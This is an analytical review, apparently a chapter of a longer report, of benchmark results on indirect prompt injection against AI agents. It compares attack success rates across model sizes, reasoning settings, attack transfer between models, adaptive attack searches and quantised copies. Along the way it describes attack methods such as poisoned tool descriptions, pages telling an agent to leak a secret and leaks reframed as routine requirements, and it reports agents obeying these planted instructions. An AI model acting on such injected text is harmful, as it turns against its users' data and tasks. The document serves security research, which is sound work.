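*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) provides the most useful data on this question so far. The researchers were testing defences, but they first ran 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo without any defence. Thirteen of these models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Every model faced the same 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. The researchers calculated the ASR on the 929 pairs in which the attacker needs a tool call, excluding the 20 in which the attacker only wants a certain sentence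 in the agent's answer. Each model ran once, at temperature zero and with reasoning switched off.

The last column below, which isn't in the paper, shows the ASR divided by benign utility, a crude adjustment for how much each model can do.

| Model | Benign utility | Successful attacks (of 929) | ASR | ASR ÷ utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.5% | 63 | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.0% | 115 | 12.4% | 0.38 |
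| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 61.9% | 156 | 16.8% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 181 | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.0% | 278 | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1% | 6 | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 75 | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 357 | 38.4% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 33 | 3.6% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.7% | 191 | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 114 | 12.3% | 0.13 |
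| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 90.7% | 211 | 22.7% | 0.25 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 75.3% | 296 | 31.9% | 0.42 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 52.6% | 131 | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| LFM2.5 2.6B | 72.2% | 115 | 12.4% | 0.17 |

A buyer who looked for the lowest ASR would choose Gemma 4 E2B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 1.7B, but each of these completes fewer than 40% of ordinary tasks. Within the original Qwen3 series and within Gemma 4, larger models are both more useful and easier to hijack. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between benign utility and successful attacks is about 0.62, but it rises to 0.79 if Qwen3.5 9B is excluded.

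For Qwen3, greater ability in the larger models could explain nearly all of the increase in attack success rate (ASR). The ASR more than quadruples between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters but stays at roughly 40% of benign utility throughout, as expected if the models attempted planted instructions at about the same rate and differed mainly in how often they could complete them.

The same explanation doesn't work for Gemma 4. The E2B model completes more ordinary tasks than Qwen3 4B, yet only 6 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 115 against Qwen3 4B. The attacks didn't distract it either, as it still completed 38.5% of its users' tasks when under attack. It may have read the planted text and ignored it. But it also used fewer tokens per task than any other model, so it may often have stopped before reaching that text. Or it may be decent at looking things up but poor at the actions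 the attackers wanted. Giving the models the attackers' tasks as ordinary requests would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues didn't do this.

Qwen3.5 is the clear exception to the idea that larger models are easier to hijack. The 9B model had 40% fewer successful attacks than the 4B model (114 against 191) and slightly higher utility. Inability can't explain a drop at 94% utility, so the larger model must be more resistant to this attack. LFM2.5 2.6B is a different kind of exception, because it is much more useful than Qwen3 8B at a third of the size. Fewer attacks succeeded against it than against Qwen3 8B, though about one in eight still did.

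Inability is even plainer in the defended runs. DRIFT, a defence that has the agent's model draw up a plan and then checks each call against it, reduced successful attacks on Granite 4.2 8B from 296 to 0, but it also reduced the share of attacked user tasks that the agent completed from 56.0% to 4.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this zero, and three others like it, to inaction. Under IPIGuard, a defence that plans the tool calls in advance, successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33 to 71, although benign utility hardly changed. The model's low attack score without a defence was evidently not a fixed property of its weights.

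### Poisoned tool descriptions

Two studies of another kind of attack, tool poisoning, report that stronger models are easier to exploit. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to third-party software. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which goes into the agent's prompt. The attacker publishes a tool whose description contains instructions for misusing other tools. The attack can work without the agent ever running the poisoned tool.

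Wang and colleagues built 1,348 such cases around 45 real MCP servers. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest ASR, 72.8%, and Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, was close behind at 70.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were all near 14%. The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

Their Qwen3 results support this conclusion for reasoning more than for size:

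| Qwen3 model | ASR, reasoning off | ASR, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is lower at 14B than at 8B, and lower at 235B than at 32B, with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning on more than doubled the ASR at every size. This is a good comparison because the weights, and so the safety training, stay the same. Greater ability may not be the only reason for the increase, since a model that reasons also spends longer on the tool descriptions and may give them more weight.

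*MCPTox* also scores some hijacks as failures. In 18.9% of the unsuccessful cases, the agent reacted to the poisoned description but called the poisoned tool instead of misusing a legitimate one, as the attacker intended. These agents were neither resistant nor simply unable, because they followed the planted text but did so incorrectly.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested eight models on 32 cases, five times each, and inspected the sandbox afterwards for evidence such as new files. Attacks succeeded 99.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 72.3% of the time against Qwen3 32B, the lowest rate. They say that weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow a complex attack. This may be right, but it fits the Qwen3 32B results poorly. The model completed 98% of its users' requests and carried out 96% of the code-injection attacks, but only 15%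 of the attacks that required running a system command. It is hard to see why a model that can do the first two would be unable to do the third. They didn't test whether Qwen3 32B could run those commands for a user, so it may have resisted that one kind of request. They also tested no small local models, so their results support claims only about strong and very strong models.

### When the stronger model does better

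If an attack needs only one simple action, inability should hardly matter, and any trend with capability has to come from resistance. Rahman and Kim (2026) ran something close to this test in *The Framing Gap*. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a fake secret it was told to protect. The page told the agent to leak the secret, and the agent made a single decision, either to send data to an address or to finish. An attack counted only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean.

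Across ten kinds of openly worded attack, with 20 trials of each, the ASR fell from 19.5% for the small llama3.1:8b to 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for GPT-4o. When the page simply told the model to leak the secret, llama3.1:8b did so in 70% of trials and GPT-4o never did. The trend isn't perfect. Among the other small models, qwen2.5:7b matched GPT-4o-mini at 10.0%, and mistral:7b had the highest ASR of all, at 26.0%.

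GPT-4o's resistance was narrow. When Rahman and Kim reworded the attack so that the leak looked like a routine technical requirement, its ASR rose from 0% to 40.0%, and the strongest versions succeeded every time. llama3.1:8b rose to 62.5% and gemma2:9b to 86.2%, while mistral:7b stayed almost unchanged at 27.5%. GPT-4o still did better than most of the small models, but nobody could have predicted its 40% from the earlier 0%. Rahman and Kim also tried three of the reworded attacks and one other on the ChatGPT product, and all 48 attempts failed. They don't know whether the product's model, its browsing tool or a separate filter was responsible.

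More recent models also combine high ability with resistance to particular attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The standard attack succeeded against it less than 10% of the time without any defence, and general inability can't explain this low ASR. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, separately measures whether an agent engages with planted content and whether the attacker gets what they want. GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of malicious pop-ups, and 42.3% of these attacks succeeded. For pop-ups and each of three similar kinds of attack, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. But attacks that the benchmark calls direct prompt injection succeeded about a third of the time against both of these models.

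### No clear trend

Other studies that cover many models find no clear relation with capability. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues found that scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, correlated only weakly with the ASR (r = −0.28). Within families, the order by size went both ways:

- Llama's ASR fell from 29.9% at 3 billion parameters to 22.0% at 8 billion.
- Gemma 3's fell from 18.7% at 12 billion to 13.8% at 27 billion.
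- Qwen's rose from 10.4% at 4 billion to 20.9% at 14 billion and 25.7% at 32 billion, although the smallest of these models is also a generation newer.

Newer commercial models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as steps it had to complete before it could finish its assigned job, and it still finished that job in 94.3% of attacked runs.

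The 29.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, the model that did worst at its users' tasks while under attack, is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that inability protects weak models. It comes from the benchmark's language-model judge, which also counted some unfinished attacks. The fixed rules gave 16.2%. For GPT-5 the two figures were almost the same (26.3% and 25.8%). The gap for the Llama model is about what one would expect if a weak model often started to follow the payload and failed halfway, but it isn't a direct count of failed attacks, because the two scores don't always cover the same runs.

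The public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues comes closer to measuring resistance alone. The organisers supplied the conversation up to the point where the agent reads the planted text, then gave the agent one turn to act, so it could not stop or go wrong before reading the text. All 13 models were large and capable. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, and these rates had a weak negative correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the effect of capability could be anything from strongly protective to modestly harmful.

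Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, though, the ASR fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Attackers chose their own targets and put uneven effort into them, so differences this small deserve little weight. The competition included no small local models, so it provides no evidence about them.

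### Informal tests on home computers

Hobbyists have tested the models that larger studies tend to omit. The blog post *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* describes a home-made agent connected to a mock industrial control system. A web page contained hidden instructions to switch on a pump, and Qwen3 4B, compressed to 4 bits and running locally, followed them. The same page hijacked open-weight models with 30, 120 and 230 billion parameters, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 were hijacked only by text written specifically for them.

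This shows that the attack can succeed against a small local model. The result is useful because the attack ended in an executed tool call, but it does not show how often the attack succeeds. The goal also suited a weak model, since the agent had to produce only one call with two arguments.

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-man alignment company, reported the opposite extreme on the forum LessWrong after more than 5,000 attempts against 42 models. Gemma 3 4B resisted all 90 attacks and answered every user's question correctly, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, failed 80 of 90. Most of the attacks only asked the model to print a nonsense code word. A 4-billion-parameter model can do that, so this looks like real resistance. The result doesn't show whether the model would refuse to misuse a tool, and Fisher's test of fraudulent refunds covered only 16 models that he classes as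 frontier. He also found four bugs in his scoring and design, including a scorer that counted the code word even when a model quoted it while declining to obey. He could rescore every response because he had saved them all.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Small Language Models* tried three attacks on each of three Qwen2.5 models. All three attacks succeeded against the 0.5B and 3B models, while the 1.5B model resisted one. The author concludes that the 3B model was more vulnerable than the 1.5B model because it follows instructions better, but a difference of one attack is far too small to support that conclusion. None of the models had tools, and a model was counted as failing even if it only described the hidden text.

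### Does the rate rise and then fall?

One hypothesis that might reconcile these results is that the attack success rate (ASR) first rises as models become able to carry out an attacker's task, then falls as developers train their better models to ignore planted instructions. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) had already plotted its models' capability against their ASR two years earlier.

If the hypothesis is right, ASR should rise with size among weak models when the attacker's task is hard, and only the fall should be visible when the task is trivial. The results fit this quite well. AgentDojo's attacks require working tool calls, and their ASR rises with size in Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Rahman and Kim's attacks require one simple action, and llama3.1:8b is easier to hijack with them than GPT-4o. Fisher's code-word attacks are simpler still, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models failed less often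 as they got larger, from 94% of trials for the smallest to 83% and then 34%. At the upper end of the range, the low rates of DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Qwen3.5 9B look like the later fall.

The hypothesis also works better with ability on the horizontal axis than with parameter count. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.5 4B have the same nominal size, but the newer model's benign utility is 90.7% instead of 33.0%, and 191 attacks succeeded against it instead of 115. Its ASR is lower relative to its utility. A newer generation can thus be both more able and more resistant and still have a higher ASR.

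Several results don't fit this pattern. Gemma 3 4B resisted every attack, although it should be too small to have received much safety training. Mistral Large 3 should be well past the peak, yet it failed nearly every test. GPT-5-Nano was much harder to hijack than GPT-5, and in *MCPTox* the ASR of the Qwen3 models falls, rises and falls again as model size increases. GPT-4o ignored every openly worded attack in one study but followed nearly every poisoned tool description in another, so its position relative to the peak can't explain both results.

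It seems more accurate to treat ability and resistance as separate quantities that often grow together but don't have to. Ability depends on the model, the harness and the difficulty of the attacker's task. Resistance depends on the kind of attack and on training, which differs between developers and between models from one developer. ASR rises and then falls when a developer increases ability first and resistance later. The weakness of this account is that it can explain any ASR after the fact, by assuming levels of ability and resistance whose product matches it. Testing the account requires measuring ability separately.

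### Counting only what the model could have done

The direct way to do this is to give the model each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request, with no attack present. Researchers can then calculate a conditional ASR over the attacks whose goal the model can achieve.

In an invented example, two models each face 100 attacks. The weak model can carry out 20 of the attackers' tasks when its user asks, and 12 attacks succeed, all of them among those 20. The strong model can carry out 90, and 18 attacks succeed. The weak model has the lower ordinary ASR (12% against 18%) but the higher conditional ASR (12/20 = 60% against 18/90 = 20%), so it follows planted instructions far more readily when it is able to carry them out. The ordinary ASR is still the better guide to what the agent will do today, so both figures are worth having.

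Some benchmarks use a simpler correction, dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of valid outputs. *InjecAgent* (2024) found that models with higher ratings for general ability also produced more valid outputs, and cited this to support its view that invalid outputs reflect inability. Wang and colleagues follow *InjecAgent* in using this correction in *MCPTox*. It is easy to apply because it needs no additional runs, but it can mislead.

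Conditional ASR can mislead because the attack can affect whether an output is valid. Suppose a model faces 100 attacks. It follows 60 but produces invalid calls in 40 of those cases, and it ignores the other 40 attacks and produces valid outputs. It has 60 valid outputs and 20 successful attacks, so its conditional ASR is 33%. A second model follows only 20 attacks, all with valid calls, and ignores the other 80 but produces invalid calls for 40 of its user's tasks. Its conditional ASR is also 20 out of 60, although it followed a third as many attacks. *InjecAgent* reports valid rates both with and without an attack, which at least lets readers see whether the attacks themselves produce invalid outputs.

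Testing the attackers' tasks separately avoids this problem but creates another, because each model is then scored on a different set of tasks. A weak model's set will contain mostly easy ones. Suppose two models both follow 60% of planted instructions when the task is easy and 20% when it is hard. The weak model can do only the easy tasks, so its conditional ASR is 60%. The strong model can do equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, so its conditional ASR is 40%. The strong model looks more resistant, even though both models follow planted instructions at the same rate on tasks of the same difficulty.

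Researchers can remove this bias by comparing models only on tasks that all of them can do, although this makes the test smaller and easier. To establish which tasks those are, they need to run each one several times, because a capable model may fail once by chance. These runs should use the same harness as the attack test and a prompt of similar length, because a small model that can create a calendar entry when its user asks for nothing else may be unable to do so after reading ten emails.

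## Attacks tuned to one model and tried on another

People who develop an attack usually try it on a particular model and keep the wordings that work, so the finished text suits that model. *Transfer* is the success of an attack developed against one model (the source) on another (the target). Researchers usually express it as the share of attacks that worked on the source and also work on the target. Anyone who repeats a published attack on a small local model is running a transfer test, often without meaning to.

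### Text, procedure and idea

Suppose the prankster in the choir example tried thirty versions of his line on an agent at home before one put a cactus in his own calendar. A friend wants to repeat the prank on Marta's agent, which runs on a different model. He could paste in the exact text that worked. He could repeat the procedure, trying versions on Marta's model until one succeeds. Or he could write his own line, borrowing only the idea that a request hidden in a newsletter can end up in a calendar.

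Attacks tuned to one model can give very different results on another. In a related comparison, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the scenarios. AgentDojo's standard attack text hijacked an agent running Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of AgentDojo's pairs, but the same text failed in all 41 scenarios that Gray Swan AI released after its public competition. An automated search that started with this text and kept reworking it, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 12 of the 41. Another search, which also worked through a catalogue of known techniques, succeeded in 14. These results don't measure transfer between models, but they show that an agent can resist one text in every scenario and still be vulnerable to others.

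If the text fails, that is evidence that this text doesn't work on this model, but not evidence against the procedure or the idea. A failed search is better evidence that the model resists, but only against searches of similar length and skill. The idea is almost impossible to refute because a better writer might still succeed, so a paper that claims only that the idea works claims very little about any particular model.

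### From Qwen3 4B to GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues tested two automated methods of searching for attack texts, as well as the texts these methods produced. One method had access to the target model's internals. The other relied only on the target's responses and used GPT-5 to write and revise the texts. The researchers chose 80 pairs of user task and injection task from AgentDojo, 20 in each environment. They ran each search four times and tried every resulting text six times.

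The attack success rate against Qwen3 4B was 45.2% without access to model internals and 24.1% with it. The extra information seems to have helped little. In two of the environments, the search did about as well when the researchers replaced the guidance from the internals with random choices.

The search that doesn't use the model's internals also worked when run directly against GPT-5, though much less often. About 5% of attempts succeeded, and 30% of the pairs had at least one success in four attempts.

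The texts did not. For 20 of the pairs, the researchers took texts that had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They did this only with texts from the method that used the internals. Some of these texts were written for one pair of tasks and others for many tasks at once:

| Target | ASR, text for one pair | ASR, text for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
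| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Qwen3 235B is almost 60 times the size of the source model, but about a quarter of the attacks worked on it. A shared family seems to matter more here than similar size, probably because the models share much of their training.

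Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on small open models do not transfer to GPT-5, but they tested only texts optimised on one model with the less successful of the two methods. These texts were mostly near-meaningless strings around the attacker's request. The readable texts from the other method were not tested and might transfer better. There is some reason to doubt this, because the readable texts that worked on Qwen3 4B often included a claim of authority to override the user's task, and such texts mostly failed on GPT-5. The texts that hijacked GPT-5 looked like ordinary content that the task required.

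### Why attacks found on strong models carry over better

The best-known figures on transfer between agents come from Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They tested six models on copies of popular websites, with 630 combinations of task and planted text, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

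The table shows how each model compares with GPT-5. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Benign utility | Successful attacks (of 630) | GPT-5's successes that also work here | This model's successes that also work on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
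| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 73.8% | 56.7% |

Korgul and colleagues interpret this to mean that most attacks that break the strongest model also break the weaker ones, while many that break a weak model fail on the strongest. An attacker could then develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

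The asymmetry is weak evidence for this. The 88.8% and the 26.0% in the DeepSeek-R1 row describe the same 71 attacks, divided by GPT-5's 80 successes and by DeepSeek-R1's 273. Any two models with such different totals would show a similar gap. The size of the overlap is better evidence. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, they would share about 35 successful attacks by chance (80 × 273/630). They share 71, which is about twice as many and close to the maximum of 80.

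The overlap may also come partly from the tasks rather than the wording of the planted text, since some situations may be risky for every agent. The researchers gave each task a fixed spot for the text and either a button or a link, and 77 of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 involved buttons. The texts were also fixed templates that nobody had tuned to any of the models, so "found on GPT-5" means only that they happened to work on it.

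In the public competition, participants developed attacks against particular models, although the organisers hid the models' names. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing the two sets on the same target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, avoids the problem with the totals. The gap is still large, with a success rate of at least 44% for the Opus attacks and 1% for the Qwen attacks. However, participants could reuse a successful text on other models, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

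One likely reason for the difference is that a search against a weak model stops too early. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studies text planted in scientific papers to influence AI reviewers. Texts tuned on GPT-5 raised the scores given by DeepSeek's model by 2.72 points and those given by GPT-5 itself by 2.23, while texts tuned on DeepSeek's model raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. DeepSeek's model had already given an average score of 9.90 in response to the untuned attack, so the search against it ended after 1.1 rounds on average, and the texts were barely tuned.

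A trained attacker can also work against models it wasn't trained on. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write attacks, ending with a strong target, GPT-5.6-Terra. Without further training, it hijacked six other models in 6.6% to 71.4% of single attempts, and in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases within ten attempts. A standard fixed text scored 0% on five of the six and 3.6% on the other. Here the trained attacker itself carried over, writing new text for every scenario without feedback from the new target. Training first on an easy target, GPT-4o-mini, didn't prepare an attacker for a hard one, GPT-5.6-Luna. After training on both, it succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna in only 1.4% of cases within ten attempts.

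### Models too weak to finish the attack

The subset reading accounts for differences in how well models resist an attack, but not in how well they can carry it out. An attack that needs four correct tool calls could succeed on GPT-5 and fail on a 4-billion-parameter model that is just as likely to follow the planted text.

In the data from Korgul and colleagues, the closest test of whether attacks carry over to a weaker model is Llama 4 Maverick, which completed only 22% of ordinary tasks. GPT-5's attacks worked on it less often than on any other model, but still succeeded 73.8% of the time. The agent only had to click on something, and an attack with a harder goal would probably have carried over less well.

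The Llama 4 Maverick results also show that a high transfer rate does not prove that the source model is robust. Korgul and colleagues say that transferability correlates with robustness, but attacks that succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick worked on the other five models 70.4% of the time on average, slightly more than those that succeeded on Claude Sonnet 3.7 (68.9%). Llama 4 Maverick fails at almost four out of five ordinary tasks, so it seems unlikely to resist attacks as well as Claude does. If few attacks succeed on a model, for whatever reason, they may be mainly the easiest ones, which work on nearly every model.

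None of these transfer tests took attacks found on a strong model and tried them on one with 12 billion parameters or fewer, which is what someone repeating a published demonstration at home is most likely to do. The subset reading suggests that the attack text should often work if the attacker's goal takes one simple call. If the goal takes several calls, the text may or may not work.

Here too, it helps to test the attackers' tasks as ordinary requests first. Damianakis and Psounis ran Qwen3.6-35B on each task up to 50 times and used the share of tasks it completed at least once as a rough ceiling on the attack success rate. If a small model never completes a task even when its user asks, a failed attack with that goal is no evidence about transfer.

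### Attacks developed for the model under test

A low ASR for an old attack on a new model may mean only that nobody has yet tried hard to attack the new one. The ASR that CAISI measured on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% to 81% when its team used new attacks. The team developed these with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, using a random selection of user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment, and measured them on the remaining tasks there. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so the team had not merely fitted them to a few tasks. The experiment did not test whether they would work on another model.

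More recent automated attacks show the same pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original attack texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and a search of up to 64 attempts per task raised this to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The search also changed the order of the models. Kimi K2 had a lower attack success rate than Claude Sonnet 5 with the original texts (0.59% against 2.05%) but a higher one after the search (95.41% against 30.66%).

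Part of such an increase comes from having more attempts, but better text also contributes. When Damianakis and Psounis ran the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, its first attempt succeeded in 42.6% of pairs, compared with 10.4% for the fixed text. Within 41 attempts, it succeeded in 84.1%.

Adapting the attack doesn't always help this much. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed text succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and the best of several adaptive attackers succeeded in 6. The model may be robust, or all of those attackers may have been too weak.

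The choice of attacking model can change the result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the search method the same and changed the model that ran it. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 21% of scenarios within 150 attempts when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the attacker, and in 69% when Gemini 4 Argon was. No attack by Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but 13% of attacks by a copy of Gemini 4 Argon did. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write their multi-task texts, the ASR on Qwen3 4B, a small target, fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

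Someone repeating a published search on a home computer may save money by using the same small local model as both attacker and target. This weakens the attack and also changes the target, so a failure could come from either.

Repeating the original search exactly is often impossible. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most developers of adaptive attacks withhold their code or attacker models because others might misuse them. The one open tool they tried succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, and their own method succeeded in 6, a difference too small to conclude much about either. Damianakis and Psounis ran three other attackers from publicly released code, so Kurakin and colleagues seem too pessimistic in calling this tool the only reproducible open-source attacker available.

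A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's strength. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence, describes a failed search that never received a signal for telling better attacks from worse ones. It does not count this failure as evidence that the defence is robust.

### What a fixed public attack set can show

A fixed public set of attack texts is useful for comparisons because anybody can run it unchanged. If the same texts give a different result on the same model after somebody compresses it or edits its chat template, the cause must be something other than the attack. An adaptive search makes such comparisons harder because it may write different texts each time.

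A success with a fixed text also shows that the agent is vulnerable, provided the scoring is right. A low score is much harder to interpret, because the score for a fixed set of attacks is at best a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with a low ASR under AgentDojo's built-in attacks had an ASR of up to 50.0% under adaptive attacks.

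Results also depend on how the publishers chose the texts. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks from their competition, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B but on none of the closed models they tested. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but anyone who runs the public set against one of those closed models should expect an attack success rate near zero, even though the competition's full data show that all of them can be hijacked.

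Fixed sets of attacks have lost most of their value for measuring the security of the strongest models. Kurakin and colleagues say that such attacks stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Fixed sets can still reveal large differences between small local models. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the same AgentDojo pairs had success rates from 0.6% to 38.4% on these models. However, those rates don't measure how any of the models would fare against someone who tuned the attack.

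## How quantisation changes the result

Someone repeating an attack at home usually runs a quantised copy of the model. The original experiment may have used the full-precision weights or a different quantised copy with the same name.

### Rounding four weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with a whole number from a short list, and keeps a scale for turning that number back into roughly the original weight. Suppose a model contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. A simple 4-bit method uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight has to become 7, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10. The method divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result:

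| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the products. For inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the original weights give 0.64 and the restored weights give 0.40. In a real model many such errors cancel out, but some remain. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, the scale shrinks to about 0.0055, and no weight is off by more than 0.003.

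One large weight reduces the precision of all the weights that share its scale. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would become zero. Quantisation tools therefore split the weights into small groups, often 32 to 128 weights each, and give each group its own scale.

These errors change the text when two possible next tokens are almost equally probable. The model then picks a different token, and the rest of the reply continues from there. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how often this happens by giving three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters harmful requests and the first few tokens of a compliant reply. Kaya reran two of the original models and got identical text, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the originals exactly. A judge's verdict also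 changed on 3% to 10% of the replies. The overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed, because the verdicts changed in both directions. A single attack that works on the original and fails on the compressed copy is therefore very weak evidence that compression made the model safer.

### Memory, formats and the meaning of "4-bit"

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB for its weights at 16 bits each, since 16 bits are two bytes. At 8 bits it needs 8 GB, and at 4 bits 4 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because they also store the scales. If each group of 64 weights comes with two 16-bit numbers, that adds half a bit per weight. The table applies the sizes per weight that Kaya reports to an 8-billion-parameter model:

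| Format | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantised | 16 | 16 GB |
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.0 | 5.0 GB |
| Q4_K_M | about 5.0 | about 5 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.5 | 4.5 GB |

The prompt and the software also use memory. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gives roughly 6.5 GB for a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters.

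The names on download pages can refer to a file format, a recipe for storing weights, a method for choosing rounded values or the set of values available. GGUF is a file format used by the programs llama.cpp and Ollama, and it can hold weights at many levels of precision. Q4_K_M, a popular recipe for GGUF files, stores most weights in 4 bits and some in more. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) is a method for choosing the rounded values. It runs the model on sample text to find which weights matter most for the output, and protects those from large errors. GPTQ also uses sample text but chooses the values differently. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) explains that NF4 replaces the evenly spaced values with 16 levels that suit weights following a bell curve.

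"INT4" means only that the stored numbers are 4-bit integers. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) lists INT4 and AWQ as separate formats, while *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses AWQ to make its INT4 copies.

Two people can both run "Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits" and have different weights in memory, and this difference affects how well the model performs ordinary tasks. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantised configurations and found that models at the same bit width ranged from barely degraded to severely degraded. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) tested code writing and found that one 4-bit method often matched or beat the original model, while another was significantly worse on the more complex tasks.

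The format may affect refusals even more. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Q4_K_M never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 percentage points, according to the judge. The largest change was 56.8 points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ. Some of the affected models still answered ordinary questions well, so a user who checked only text quality would have missed the change in refusals.

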